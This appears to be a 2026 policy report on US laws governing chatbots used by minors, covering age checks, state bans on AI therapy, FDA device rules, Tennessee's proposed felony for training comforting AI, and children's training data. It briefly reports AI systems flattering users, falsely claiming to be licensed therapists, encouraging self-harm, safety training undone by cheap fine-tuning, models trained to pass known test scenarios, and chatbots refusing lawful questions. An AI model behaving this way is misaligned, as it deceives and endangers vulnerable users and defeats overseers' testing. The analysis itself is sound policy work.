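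Google publicly supported the bills in Hawaii, Nebraska and Arizona, and its representative suggested changes to the text at a Hawaii hearing in March. Google did not answer questions about its role. Koustubh Bagchi of the Chamber of Progress, a trade group whose members include Google and OpenAI, said he had seen no model bill. He said Google had been "consistent on what they want to see" when it worked with legislators on particular provisions. Marjorie Connolly of the Tech Oversight Project, a campaign group, called it a familiar tactic in which lobbyists supply the full text of a bill.

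The evidence shows that Google tried to influence several bills, which is ordinary lobbying, and that the bills shared unusual wording, but it doesn't establish that Google wrote that wording. Legislators often copy from one another, which could explain why all six bills resembled Oregon's law. The exemptions the bills shared must have come from somewhere else, because Oregon's law didn't have them. Five of the six bills eventually became law, Nebraska's as part of another bill, though legislators may have removed some of the exemptions by then.

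Ambrose recommends clear definitions with carve-outs, and some exemptions are reasonable. A bank's customer-service bot, for example, has little need to remind users to take a break. New York exempts a tool only if it can't go off topic. That seems to protect children better than an exemption based on primary purpose, because a teenager can confide in a homework helper whatever its maker intended.

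### Age checks and bans

New York prohibits chatbot operators from offering unsafe features to any user until they have determined by an approved method that the user is not a minor. Operators can accept a user's word that she is a minor, but they can't rely on her word alone that she is an adult. They must offer more than one method, including one that either needs no government ID or keeps the user anonymous to the operator. They must delete the age data immediately after the determination unless another law requires them to keep it.

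California lets operators either determine users' ages, using the signal from the phone or app store where it exists, or apply the child protections to all users. The second option avoids age checks but would put adults under the same two-hour daily limit until the operator knew they were adults, so few companion apps are likely to choose it.

Ambrose opposes age checks for all users, bans for minors, content restrictions, time limits, bans on targeted advertising and laws that "scapegoat sycophancy". SB 1119 contains most of these measures. Ambrose argues that age checks inconvenience adults and make chatbot companies collect more personal information. Bagchi goes further, arguing that nobody can verify that a user is a minor "without being privacy invasive". He was discussing Hawaii's "reasonable certainty" standard, which he thinks could push companies to check ages or watch users closely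 even though the bill doesn't require it.

The Office of Senator Steve Padilla replies that the California signal protects privacy because an app receives an age range rather than a document. This is a fair answer to the complaint about ID. The signal looks similar to the child flag that Ambrose favours. The main difference is that parents would choose whether to set Ambrose's flag, while California requires apps to ask for the signal. Neither helps much when a child borrows an adult's phone. Jai Jaisimha of the Transparency Coalition, an advocacy group, calls the narrow knowledge standards a "technical loophole" that lets companies ignore users who are obviously young. He is right that a law without an age check mostly protects children who are honest about their age.

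Business groups object that New York's law amounts to a ban. The Business Council's *S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)*, written about an earlier version, argues that the bill would effectively keep minors from essential tools and would cover educational and general-purpose products. Advocates describe their approach as product regulation. EPIC's *People-First Chatbot Bill* (2026), a privacy group's model for state legislators, "does not outlaw chatbots" and treats them like other products that companies must make safe. Sam Hiner of the Young People's Alliance fears that legislators who pass weak laws would feel they had fixed the problem and move on.

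The advocates have the stronger argument for banning chatbots from encouraging self-harm, secrecy or sexual roleplay, since a child loses nothing useful. The case for banning opinions, follow-up questions about feelings and memory of earlier distress is much weaker. Friendlier chatbots left adults more attached in the British trial, but no study has tested New York's restrictions on teenagers. Some of those restrictions would also remove things that a good crisis response needs.

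Strict rules also give companies a reason to exclude minors. Under SB 1119, an operator that admits no children avoids the audits, the parental controls and the fourteen behavioural limits, and must do little more than check ages and publish how it does so. Anthropic already restricts its Claude app to adults. If other companies follow, a teenager whom the age check misses will use the adult version, protected only by the general crisis protocol.

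## May a state stop a chatbot from giving mental-health advice?

A state can stop a company from selling a chatbot as a therapist, and Illinois and Nevada have banned AI therapy itself. But none of these laws clearly prevents a general-purpose chatbot from answering a teenager who asks about panic attacks, and general-purpose chatbots are what most young people use for this kind of help.

These laws draw on professional licensing. Under a licensing law, the state decides who is qualified, reserves certain work or titles for those people, and penalises anyone else who does the work or uses the title. The law rarely defines good advice. A chatbot can't hold a licence, so legislators have had to choose what to reserve for humans.

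### Reserving the work, the title or neither

Illinois's *Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act*, in force since August 2025, forbids anyone to provide, advertise or offer therapy to the public, including through AI, unless a licensed professional conducts it. The act defines therapy as services "to diagnose, treat, or improve an individual's mental health or behavioral health". Licensed therapists may use AI for scheduling and notes, but they may not let it hold therapeutic conversations with clients or "detect emotions or mental states". The ban on detecting mental states could backfire, because it arguably covers a classifier that spots suicidal thoughts in a client's messages.

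Nevada's ban uses a narrower test. The Nevada Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 406* (2025) bars companies from offering an AI system "specifically programmed" to do what would count as professional mental-health care if a person did it. It also bars them from claiming, even implicitly, that a system can provide such care, and from presenting an avatar as a therapist, counsellor or doctor. Public schools may not use AI to do the mental-health work of their counsellors, psychologists or social workers. The Vermont Legislature passed a ban closer to Illinois's, *H.816* (2026), which exempts approved research studies.

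Utah allows mental-health chatbots but regulates how companies run them. Under the Utah Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Applications Relating to Mental Health* (2025), the chatbot must disclose that it is AI before someone first uses it, when they return after a week away, and whenever they ask. Companies may not sell users' messages or use them to choose adverts for other products.

Utah also offers suppliers a defence against certain licensing charges, such as practising without a licence. To qualify, according to Counsel Stack's *Mental health chatbots*, a copy of that part of the state code, a supplier must file a safety policy with the state, involve licensed therapists, test the chatbot before and after release, and keep records of the foundation models and training data behind it. The defence is optional, so Utah doesn't force anyone to document training data. But a small firm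 that rents a model might not be able to get that information from the developer, and then couldn't use the defence.

Tennessee's SB 1580, in force since July 2026, restricts only how AI systems are marketed. According to LexBlog (2026), it forbids anyone who develops or deploys an AI system from advertising or representing to the public that the system "is or is able to act as a qualified mental health professional". A separate Tennessee bill, SB 1493, concerns AI training. MultiState's *How States Are Regulating AI Mental Health Chatbots* reports that Idaho enacted a law similar to SB 1580 in the same week as Tennessee.

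| State | What the law bars or requires | Main exemptions | Penalty and enforcer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois | Bars therapy, including by AI, unless a licensed professional conducts it | Religious counselling, peer support, and public self-help or educational materials that don't purport to offer therapy | Up to $10,000 per violation; Department of Financial and Professional Regulation |
| Nevada | Bars AI specifically programmed to deliver professional care, and claims that AI can deliver it | Advertising for self-help products that don't purport to offer such care; administrative tools for professionals | Up to $15,000 per violation; state health division |
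| Utah | Requires disclosure and limits data sales and advertising | Chatbots that only give scripted exercises or only connect users with human therapists | Up to $2,500 per violation; Division of Consumer Protection |
| Tennessee | Bars claims that AI is, or can act as, a qualified professional | None in the central rule | Private lawsuits |

### A question about panic attacks

Suppose a 16-year-old girl tells a general-purpose chatbot that she gets panic attacks at school and asks what to do. The chatbot explains what a panic attack is, suggests a slow breathing exercise and offers to help her plan a talk with the school counsellor. Neither the company nor the chatbot has ever called the chatbot a therapist.

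This reply is lawful under Tennessee's SB 1580, however bad the advice is. But a company would probably break that law by advertising an app as "your AI therapist", even if the app were careful and well tested and nobody had used it yet.

The harder case in Tennessee is a chatbot that tells the girl, when she asks, that it is a licensed therapist. Two researchers told a federal hearing in November 2025 that many chatbots make this false claim. The company could argue that a sentence its model made up in a private chat isn't a representation "to the public". Nevada's law deals with this more directly because it covers a company that "knowingly" causes or programs a system to make such a claim, but the company could still deny that it knew. According to the California Board of Behavioral Sciences (2026), California's AB 489 bars both developers and deployers from having an AI system imply,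 through certain terms or phrases, that it is a licensed health care provider.

Utah's law applies only if the product is a "mental health chatbot". To count as one, a product must hold conversations that resemble confidential talks with a therapist, and either its supplier must claim, or a reasonable person must believe, that it can provide therapy or help users manage or treat mental health conditions. The law could cover general-purpose chatbots that nobody markets for mental health, because a reasonable person might believe that one can help with panic attacks. Even if the law applied, the chatbot could give the girl the same advice, but it would have to remind her that it is AI, and the company could not use her message to sell her an anxiety remedy.

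In Nevada the reply is probably lawful because a chatbot built to answer almost anything isn't "specifically programmed" for mental-health care. A regulator could cite the mental-health experts who helped OpenAI retrain ChatGPT. But teaching a chatbot to recognise distress and refer people to help is very different from teaching it to treat them, and a court might not regard training as programming.

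The answer is least certain in Illinois. The definition of therapy there could cover a breathing exercise for panic attacks, because the exercise is meant to "improve" mental health. The exemption for self-help materials clearly protects a leaflet, but a reply written for one girl is less obviously material "available to the public". The sensible reading is that the exemption protects an ordinary assistant that doesn't purport to offer therapy, since otherwise much everyday encouragement would be illegal. Still, a cautious company facing a penalty of $10,000 per violation might prefer its chatbot to refuse the question.

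Now suppose the chatbot tells her that she has panic disorder and sets her a six-week course of exercises with daily check-ins. Illinois would have a much stronger case. Nevada would still have to show that the company had specifically programmed the system to do this, and Tennessee's title law would still not apply. California's SB 1119 will address the reply more directly, because it targets behaviours including attempts to diagnose or treat a child.

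### Why harmful advice is hard to define

None of the four state laws defines harmful advice. One difficulty is that information, support and treatment overlap. "Panic attacks usually pass within minutes" is information, "that sounds frightening" is support, and a course of exercises for a diagnosed disorder is treatment. But Illinois's definition of therapeutic communication includes "emotional support, reassurance, or empathy" offered to a distressed person in a clinical or professional setting, so the same comforting sentence can be therapeutic communication in a clinic and ordinary conversation elsewhere. A chatbot on a minor's phone doesn't fit neatly into either setting.

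The distinction between a general statement and advice fitted to a person is just as hard to maintain. A self-help writer doesn't know the reader, and the reader knows that. A chatbot may begin with equally general statements but become more specific as the user adds details. If the girl says that her attacks happen in chemistry class, it may suggest leaving the room whenever one starts. Leaving might help that afternoon, but regularly avoiding the classroom can keep the panic going.

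A true general statement can still be dangerous for a particular person. Telling someone that panic attacks are harmless is usually reassuring, but it could be a serious mistake if her racing heart comes from an undiagnosed heart condition. According to the FDA's *Digital Health Advisory Committee (DHAC) Meeting Brief Summary* (2025), the minutes of the November hearing, the agency's advisers believed that diagnosis requires ruling out other conditions, assessing severity and detecting suicidality. They agreed that current AI systems can't do these things reliably.

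Legislators could define harm by its outcome, but whether a patient gets better or worse doesn't reliably show whether the advice was good. They could list forbidden content, which works for encouragement of self-harm but would miss the suggestion about chemistry class. A very broad ban would also run into constitutional limits on regulating speech, because talk therapy consists of words.

Utah's defence comes closest to a professional standard. The supplier's policy must describe testing to ensure that the chatbot poses "no greater risk" than therapy with a licensed therapist. This comparison is fairer than demanding perfection, but making it would require a large, expensive trial. If 5% of therapy patients got seriously worse over some period, showing with conventional statistical confidence that the chatbot's rate was less than one percentage point higher would take roughly 7,500 people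 in each group. The statute doesn't specify a trial, so most suppliers will probably rely on scripted conversations and expert judgement.

### When a chatbot is a medical device

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, which can include software. According to the FDA's *Digital Health Advisory Committee (DHAC) Executive Summary* (2025), software is a device if its maker intends it to diagnose, treat, cure, mitigate or prevent a disease, unless a specific exclusion applies. The agency can infer intent from the maker's statements, the product's design and the circumstances of its distribution, so a disclaimer doesn't necessarily keep a product from being a device.

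The same breathing exercise can fall into three regulatory categories. An app that offers it for exam stress is probably a wellness product. Covington's *FDA Issues Revised Guidance on General Wellness Products* (2026) explains that federal law does not treat software as a medical device if it only encourages a healthy lifestyle and is unrelated to disease. Northeastern University's *New Published FDA Guidance* (2026) lists claims to "promote relaxation or manage stress" among the FDA's wellness examples. An app that offers the exercise as a "skill of the day" to patients with a diagnosed psychiatric condition may be a device, but the FDA chooses not to enforce its device requirements because the risk is low. A chatbot sold as a treatment for panic disorder would be a device, and its maker would ordinarily need FDA authorisation before selling it.

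A general-purpose chatbot that suggests the exercise to the girl has no stated medical purpose, so it probably won't be regulated as a medical device. The chair of the November 2025 meeting said its focus would not be broadly available generative AI tools.

Diana Zuckerman, who heads a health-research organisation, told the meeting that the categories of wellness tool and medical device overlap, and that vulnerable users can move quickly from mild problems to a crisis. Thomas Hull of Slingshot AI, which makes a support app called Ash, argued that generative wellness products can remain low-risk under existing guidance. Zuckerman's objection is hard to address with marketing rules, because a conversation about exam stress can turn to suicide even if the company's advertising stays the same.

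### What the FDA's advisers said, and what followed

The FDA asked its advisers about a hypothetical prescription chatbot for adults with major depression, then about versions with less and less supervision. Some panelists seemed shocked by the questions, according to Craven (2025), *FDA questions on genAI-enabled chatbots raise concerns from expert panel*. They saw benefits, especially for people who struggle to get care, but considered over-the-counter sale much riskier than prescription, and riskier still if the chatbot also diagnosed people no clinician had seen.

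The final question concerned patients aged 21 and under. The advisers wanted large, well-controlled trials in young people, continuous oversight by clinicians and designs suited to each age group. The minutes record "strong discomfort" with over-the-counter or autonomous use. The FDA's *24 Hour Summary of the Digital Health Advisory Committee* (2025) adds that the advisers saw a possible benefit for young people who can't see a therapist because of stigma or resistance from their parents. The girl's conversation about panic attacks involves no prescription or clinician, so it is much closer to the over-the-counter or autonomous use that troubled the advisers most than to the use they were willing to consider.

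In August 2026, the FDA published a discussion paper on generative AI in medical devices of every kind. Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, counts 26 questions, including some on "master files" for foundation models. A master file generally lets one company give the FDA confidential information that another company's application can rely on, which could help a small firm that rents its model. The FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, the web page for the paper, stresses that it is not guidance and proposes no change in policy. Hundreds of comments arrived, according to Reuter (2026), in *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?*

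One idea in the paper is in tension with the advisers' wishes. Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026) reports that the FDA is considering whether to accept more uncertainty before a product goes on sale in exchange for more monitoring afterwards. That could bring useful products to patients sooner. But Michael Abrams of Public Citizen had warned the advisers about approving products first and finding the problems later, and wanted autonomous AI therapy kept from children until trials had proved it safe and effective in adults.

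Moen (2026), who writes for an app company, reports in *Is AI therapy FDA-approved?* that the FDA had authorised no generative AI product for a mental-health condition by late September 2026. A company that wants to sell an AI therapist therefore has no authorised product to use as a model. A company may never need to apply for FDA authorisation if it avoids medical claims.

### What clinicians' bodies want

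Professional associations have campaigned for some of these laws. Nevada's social workers' association, NASW-NV, says in *AI regulation in Nevada* that it led the push for the state's law because platforms were offering "therapy" without credentials or oversight. The April 2026 version of California's SB 903 would have reserved psychotherapy for licensed professionals. The bill's sponsors included associations of psychologists and family therapists, according to the California Board of Behavioral Sciences' *Bill Analysis* (2026).

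Therapists also have an economic interest in these bans. Data Privacy + Security Insider's *Illinois Enacts Act Prohibiting AI Therapy* (2025) reports that the Illinois law's stated aims included protecting providers' jobs as well as patients and vulnerable children. The safety argument could still be right, but the economic interest is a good reason to ask what patients might lose. Reason Foundation's *Nevada’s ban on AI therapists highlights regulation based on fear* argues that Nevada may deny its residents a safe and effective new treatment.

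Nicholas Jacobson of Dartmouth gave the best support for that argument at the FDA meeting. His team first trained models on peer-support forums and therapy transcripts, but their replies were unsafe or ineffective. The team then wrote its own training material, based on cognitive behavioural therapy, for a chatbot called Therabot. In a randomised trial, Therabot produced strong improvements in symptoms of depression, anxiety and eating disorders. Humans reviewed every message, so the trial doesn't show that Therabot would be safe unsupervised.

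A company that offered Therabot to the public in Illinois as standalone therapy would break the law, however good Therabot's trial results were. A general-purpose chatbot with no such trial could probably keep answering questions about panic attacks, as long as it never claimed to offer therapy. This is a serious weakness of the bans, because they most restrict the products whose makers are most open about their purpose and most likely to test them as treatments.

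The national bodies asked the FDA for something more flexible. Vaile Wright of the American Psychological Association wanted stronger evidence before and after a product's release and a public list of FDA-cleared tools. Brooke Trainum of "the APA" (probably the American Psychiatric Association) said there was no high-quality evidence that generative AI can deliver mental health treatment. Her judgement was harsher than Jacobson's. She wanted standard labels, human oversight and restricted access for high-risk uses. The minutes don't record either of them asking for a complete ban. Wright's list would help parents tell a tested treatment from a wellness app, though by Moen's count it would not yet include any generative chatbots.

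## What happens when a law is aimed at training itself?

Licensing laws apply to what a company sells or claims, but a state could also try to control how a developer trains a model. Tennessee came closest in 2026 with a bill that would have made it a felony to train an AI to comfort people. Legislators turned it into a study before either chamber passed it. In May, Public Citizen's tracker of state chatbot bills listed no other bill that would have outlawed a kind of training. Limits on using children's conversations as training data have advanced further, and federal rules already include one for children under 13.

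### What Tennessee's bill would have banned

Tennessee's *Senate Bill 1493*, as filed by Senator Becky Massey on December 18, 2025, would have made it a crime to "knowingly train" AI for any of eight purposes. Few people would defend some of these, such as encouraging suicide or homicide, or urging people to isolate themselves from family and friends. But the list also included providing emotional support, acting as a companion, and simulating a human being, "including in appearance, voice, or other mannerisms".

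Every item on the list would have been a Class A felony, which carries 15 to 60 years in prison in Tennessee. Anyone "aggrieved" by a violation could also have sued for their actual losses or a fixed $150,000, plus punitive damages. A court could have ordered the company to retrain the AI and to shut it down until the company had corrected the problem.

The bill was much broader than a child-safety law. It applied whatever the user's age, and mentioned minors only to let a guardian or relative sue for them. A developer could commit the crime without releasing a product or hurting anybody. The crime covered training "artificial intelligence" of any kind, while the exemptions for customer-service bots, video-game characters and some voice-controlled speakers only narrowed the definition of "artificial intelligence chatbot". Read literally, the bill would have applied to a bank that trained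 its phone assistant to sound human.

The word "knowingly" would have exposed developers most for the behaviour they choose to train, which is mostly good. If a 15-year-old boy told a chatbot that everyone would be better off without him, an empathetic reply would be emotional support. OpenAI deliberately trains its models to reply that way, so a prosecutor would have had a fairly simple case. The case would have been much weaker if the chatbot had agreed with the boy, because OpenAI never meant to train a model to do that.

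The bill covered only conduct on or after July 1, 2026. A company could therefore have kept selling a companion chatbot it finished training in June, but would have risked prosecution if it fine-tuned that chatbot in August to make it safer.

National Law Review's *Tennessee's AI Bill Would Criminalize the Training of AI Chatbots* (February 2026) set out the main objections to the bill. All chatbots simulate human conversation, and voice modes had been standard for two years. Terms like "companion" are subjective. And since developers train one model for the whole country, a Tennessee felony could have changed or removed products in every state. These objections are strong, but the article's claim that developers can't train a model to converse while excluding companionship is less convincing. OpenAI has trained ChatGPT to discourage emotional reliance, and it can still hold a conversation.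 However, the bill would have required withholding all comfort, which is a far broader aim than discouraging dependence.

### How the felony became a study

The Senate Judiciary Committee recommended the bill with amendments on March 24, according to FastDemocracy's *SB1493*. Both chambers acted on it on April 23. The Senate first adopted an amendment that, according to LegiList's *SB 1493*, replaced the whole text with a plan for a new advisory council to study AI and child safety and report by the end of the year. It passed the bill 27–0. The House then replaced that text, giving the study to an existing body, the Tennessee Advisory Commission on Intergovernmental Relations (TACIR), and passed its version 88–0. The Senate agreed, 26–4. The governor signed the bill on May 22, and it is now Public Chapter 1066.

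So neither chamber passed the felony provision, and Public Chapter 1066 doesn't stop anyone from training a companion chatbot. Several websites reported otherwise. AI Productivity's *Tennessee Makes AI Companion Training a Felony Under Two New Bills*, for example, told companies that they "now face direct legal risk". The mistake is easy to make because a bill keeps its number when legislators replace its text. Nearly a month after the votes, even Public Citizen's tracker listed SB 1493 as having passed both chambers and described it as "Unlawful to train a chatbot to be manipulative".

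TACIR must report by January 31, 2027. TACIR's *Research Plan* (2026) asks how the risks to children arise from AI models and from the way people use them, and which remedies would be most effective and feasible. It describes the original bill as a ban on knowingly training an AI "in such a way as might cause" certain harms. The bill's wording was narrower and covered only training an AI *to* do the forbidden thing. Almost any training might cause harm, so a law in TACIR's words would put every developer at legal risk.

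### Why training rules are hard to write

Training shapes a chatbot's reply to the boy, but no line of code determines it. According to TACIR's plan, "even their developers don't always know precisely" how chatbots will respond.

Bad behaviour can therefore come from choices that look sensible. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update that had unintentionally made ChatGPT flatter its users. The company later said it had started training on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which had probably weakened the training signal that kept flattery in check. A legislator asked to list good training data for a mental-health chatbot might well start with therapy transcripts, which the makers of Therabot had tried, among other data, without success.

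Sometimes even a careful reading of the training data would not reveal what a model will learn from it. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) had a model with some trait, such as a fondness for owls, write long lists of numbers. They removed anything that seemed to refer to the trait, then fine-tuned a second model on the lists, and the second model acquired the trait. The same thing happened when the trait was a tendency to give harmful answers. An inspector looking at those numbers would have had no grounds to object. The effect did not appear when the two models came from different base models, so not every dataset carries this risk, but developers often train new models on text from older ones.

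This makes knowledge hard to prove, though in one respect it could be too easy to prove. Under Tennessee's criminal code, a person acts knowingly toward a result when aware that the conduct is reasonably certain to cause it. Suppose a developer's tests show that its model encourages self-harm in one of every 100,000 conversations about suicide. With enough users, the developer can be nearly certain that the model will encourage somebody to self-harm. The developer would reply that it had trained the model to do the opposite, and a jury might agree. But the prosecutor's evidence would come from the developer's own tests, so a felony like this gives companies a reason to test less.

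Another Tennessee bill avoided the problem by using a negligence standard. According to LegiList's *SB 1815*, it would have created a less serious felony for owners of AI systems that encouraged a suicidal person to attempt suicide. The felony would have applied if the owner "knew or reasonably should have known" that the system could do this and negligently left it accessible. Under that test, a company could not have protected itself by staying ignorant. The test would also have covered the product the person used, regardless of who trained the model. The Senate removed the AI provision in March 2026.

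Many people with different needs also use the same set of weights. A novelist may want a convincing suicidal character, a clinical trainer may want a simulated patient who resists help, and another adult may like having a companion. The weights don't change with the user's age, so a rule that bans a behaviour at the training stage bans it for everyone, while an age setting can restrict it for minors alone. Such a ban could also obstruct safety testing. SAFE-Teen used a language model to play distressed teenagers, and a laboratory that fine-tuned a model for that role would have been training AI to simulate a human being.

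Training can also continue after a developer releases a model. Anyone can download a model with published weights and fine-tune it, and some developers let customers fine-tune models hosted on the developers' own servers. *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (Qi, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) showed that ten harmful examples, costing under 20 cents, were enough to undo much of the safety training in an OpenAI model of the time. Fine-tuning on ordinary, harmless data also weakened the safety training, but less. SB 1493 counted developing a language model as training if the developer knew that someone would use the model to teach the AI in question. A company that publishes its weights knows that somebody will probably build a companion from them, but it usually doesn't know who. Courts would have had to decide whether that knowledge was enough to meet the bill's definition.

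Finally, behaviour is much easier to check than training. If a developer trained a model on ten trillion words, one person reading 250 words a minute without a break would need about 76,000 years to read them all. Nobody can read the resulting weights for meaning either. Software can search the text for forbidden phrases, but it would not have caught the thumbs-up ratings or the lists of numbers. To test behaviour, a regulator needs only an account and a good set of questions, each asked many times.

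### The case for regulating training anyway

The best argument for a training rule is that some failures originate in a model's weights, and only a firm that can change the weights can fix them at the source. In SAFE-Teen, an added instruction did not help chatbots respond to hints of suicide risk, whereas retraining has greatly improved ChatGPT's replies in other hard cases. A small firm that rents a model can add an outside layer or switch models, but it can't make the developer retrain. If the law penalises only the small firm, the developer may feel little pressure to fix the problem, even though it is best able to do so.

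Better training also protects people whom an operator's filters don't reach. A homework helper built on the improved model is safer even if its owner never planned for conversations about suicide. Someone who runs a downloaded model on their own computer has no filter unless they add one, so trained behaviour may be their only protection, though a determined person could remove it.

A narrower rule than Tennessee's might capture some of this benefit. The objective, meaning what counts as a good reply, is the part of training that people write down. If a developer scores replies by how long teenagers keep chatting, there will be scoring code, instructions to human raters and probably emails about why. Lawyers routinely work with such evidence. A state could forbid that objective for products aimed at minors without regulating comfort or human mannerisms. The rule would miss accidents such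 as OpenAI's flattery, which came from training on approval, not chat length. The House draft's ban on state rules about AI development would also easily apply to it, since nobody could describe it as a rule about deployment.

### Whose conversations a model may learn from

Rules about whose data a company may train on have a different purpose. If a girl tells a chatbot that she wants to stop eating, these rules keep her words from being used to train a commercial product, whether or not the product treats her well. They are also easier to enforce, because a company can record which accounts supplied its training data.

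Federal rules already limit the sharing of younger children's data for AI training. The Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA) of 1998 requires many websites and apps to get parental consent before collecting personal information from children under 13. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) revised its COPPA rule in 2025 and gave companies until April 22, 2026, to comply, according to Jones Day's *FTC Finalizes Amendments to the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act Rule* (2025). Mondaq's *The FTC's Updated COPPA Rule* explains that disclosing a child's data for AI training isn't "integral" to a service, so it requires separate parental consent. A parent can therefore let a child use an app but refuse to let its maker pass the child's messages to an AI developer.

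The protection has limits. According to Data Protection Report's *FTC's COPPA Rule changes include AI training consent requirement* (2025), the training requirement appears in the commentary that accompanies the rule. The separate consent covers disclosure to others, so a company that trains its own model on its own users' messages may need only the parent's general consent. The rule also doesn't protect the 14-year-old girl, because COPPA covers only children under 13.

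Tennessee's SB 1700 would have covered her. As introduced, the Tennessee General Assembly's *Curbing Harmful AI Technology (CHAT) Act* (2026) barred developers from training a chatbot's underlying model on a minor's inputs unless a parent had consented in writing to that specific use. The attorney general could have sought up to $25,000 per violation. Legislators also turned this bill into a TACIR study, which will begin when the SB 1493 study is finished. Public Citizen's tracker lists bills in six other states as taking a "data privacy approach", though the label may cover more than training. Three had failed by late May and none had passed.

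In Congress, the Youth AI Privacy Act would go further than requiring parental consent. Senator Markey's office says it would bar companies from using minors' personal data to train chatbots. The text that went before the Senate Commerce Committee, *S. 4199* (2026), includes a finding that chatbots often retain what users type and use it to train the underlying models. The committee approved an amended version, according to Modern Action's *Youth AI Privacy Act*.

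EPIC (2026), which supports the bill, told the committee that children should not have to give up "their intimate conversations, emotions, and vulnerabilities" to improve a product. It also pointed out that companies could still use the data where necessary to test for and address safety risks. That exception, which SB 1700 lacked, matters because chatbots are bad at recognising how teenagers hint at suicide, and real messages are probably the best guide to how they do it. But a company might describe almost any fine-tuning on teenagers' messages as addressing a risk, so regulators would need to say whether the exception covers training the chatbot itself or only testing it and training separate classifiers. Messages from simulated teenagers could replace some of the real data, though they would include only the kinds of hints that the simulation's makers had thought of.

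The industry's main complaint is that the bill would push companies to verify everyone's age. CCIA (2026), a trade association for technology companies, argues that this would happen because the bill applies when knowledge that a user is a minor is "fairly implied on the basis of objective circumstances". The worry is reasonable for the bill's other duties but weak for training. If software misclassifies an adult as a teenager, she loses nothing when the company leaves her messages out of its training data. A company could exclude every doubtful account without asking anyone for an ID, and it would have somewhat less data to train on.

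CCIA also wants the bill to exempt developers of general-purpose systems that other companies build into their chatbots. That would remove the duty from the firms most likely to do the training. The operator would still be barred from transferring a minor's data for training, so the protection would depend on a small firm's care and on its contract with a much larger one. If the data were used in training anyway, the only reliable way to remove one child's conversations from the finished model would be to train it again without them.

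### Reaching training indirectly

A state can also leave the method to the company but require it to find out how the model behaves before children use it. Utah's HB 286 would have done this through published plans. Representative Doug Fiefia argued for the bill by saying that most AI companies had already promised to make safety plans but Utah didn't require them to, according to Utah Policy's *Rep. Doug Fiefia introduces legislation to protect children and public*.

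The January 28 substitute text of the Utah Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Transparency Amendments* (2026) would have required a large developer that ran a popular chatbot to write, publish and follow a child protection plan. The plan would have had to explain how the company assessed risks to children, what it did about them, and how it used outside evaluators. The company would also have had to publish a summary of its risk assessments and their results before putting a new or substantially modified model into the chatbot. It would have had to report child safety incidents to a state office within 15 days. The maximum penalty would have been $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

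The definition of risk depended on whether the chatbot's behaviour, "if the behavior had been engaged in by a human", would count as intentionally or recklessly causing a minor's death, injury or severe emotional distress. Nobody would therefore have had to prove what the developer intended, or whether a model can intend anything.

However, the bill covered only developers that had used at least 10²⁶ calculations to train a model and had annual revenue of at least $500 million. Even then, it covered only chatbots that they ran themselves and that had at least a million monthly users. It would not have covered most dedicated companion apps, or a small firm's app built on a large developer's model. Companies would also have written their own plans. A company could still have released a model after publishing an alarming assessment of it, and could have promised less to avoid penalties for breaking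 its promises.

Some of Utah's AI policy experts worried that Fiefia's proposals would stifle progress and conflict with the Trump administration, according to Deseret News (2026). The White House did oppose HB 286, and BillTrack50 records that the House filed it with the bills that had not passed on March 6, 2026. LegiScan's *TN HB1898* shows that a similar Tennessee bill passed the House in April but not the Senate. NetChoice (2026), another trade association, told Tennessee senators that the bill would burden startups and small businesses most. That objection is weak against Utah's version, which has a $500 million threshold. The Illinois General Assembly's *SB3261* would add outside audits to the same basic design.

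California has gone furthest in this direction with SB 1119, which calls for risk assessments and reasonable measures. An operator can meet the duty to take reasonable measures by retraining its model, adding a filter or switching models.

A performance standard would go further by setting a pass mark. Another of Fiefia's failed bills, the Utah Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Amendments* (2026), would have taken a step toward one by requiring makers of companion chatbots to measure how well their safety protocols worked, help independent evaluators check them, and publish the results.

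Choosing the pass mark would be difficult. A 5% limit on failures in SAFE-Teen, for example, would have excluded every model tested. Ruling out rare failures also takes many tests. If a chatbot passes 300 randomly chosen scenarios in a row, a regulator can be about 95% confident that it fails fewer than 1% of scenarios like those. Showing that it fails fewer than one in a million would take about three million passes. The regulator would have to keep the scenarios secret and replace them often, because a developer could otherwise train its model to pass those scenarios and little else.

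Even without a pass mark, published scores could influence training. A small firm choosing a model for a homework app is unlikely to find out on its own how widely models differ on tests like SAFE-Teen. If every developer had to publish results from the same test, the firm could avoid the worst models, and the developers of those models would lose customers until they retrained them.

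## What have Congress and the White House proposed for children?

The White House has asked Congress for some federal protections for children who use chatbots. Both chambers have advanced bills, but none appears to have become law by early December 2026. The White House has also promised to leave state child-safety laws alone, but its written exception for those laws is narrow, and officials have opposed several state bills that contained protections for children.

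### The exception in the December 2025 order

In his order of December 11, 2025, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), President Trump directed two presidential advisers to draft a recommendation to Congress for a uniform federal AI policy. The recommendation "shall not propose preempting otherwise lawful State AI laws" on certain subjects, the first listed being "child safety protections".

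The exception covers only that recommendation. It doesn't apply to the AI Litigation Task Force, a Justice Department team whose sole job is to challenge state AI laws that conflict with a "minimally burdensome" national policy. It also doesn't apply to the Commerce Department's list of "onerous" state laws or to the funding conditions tied to that list. A state on the list could lose some of its federal broadband money, and agencies may ask a state to sign a binding promise not to enforce its AI law while it receives a grant. The Justice Department could therefore sue California over its chatbot law for children without breaching the order.

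The limit on the recommendation protects only laws that are "otherwise lawful", so an adviser who believes that a state's chatbot law violates the First Amendment could treat that law as unprotected. The order also creates no rights enforceable in court, so a state could not sue over a breach.

Some chatbot laws could end up on the Commerce Department's list. The department must identify laws that make AI models alter "truthful outputs", and laws that force companies to disclose or report information in a way that violates the Constitution. A rule against giving dieting tips to a 14-year-old who wants to stop eating could fall into the first group, because it may require a chatbot to withhold accurate information. California's requirement that companies report their number of crisis referrals each year could fall into the second, though a court might well find it constitutional.

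According to Fortune (2026), the White House said it wouldn't target state laws that seek to protect children, which goes further than what the order says. The administration's first known move in court was consistent with that promise. Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026) reports that the department joined a suit against Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination, the only state AI law that the order singles out. But a future attorney general could abandon this restraint without any change to the order.

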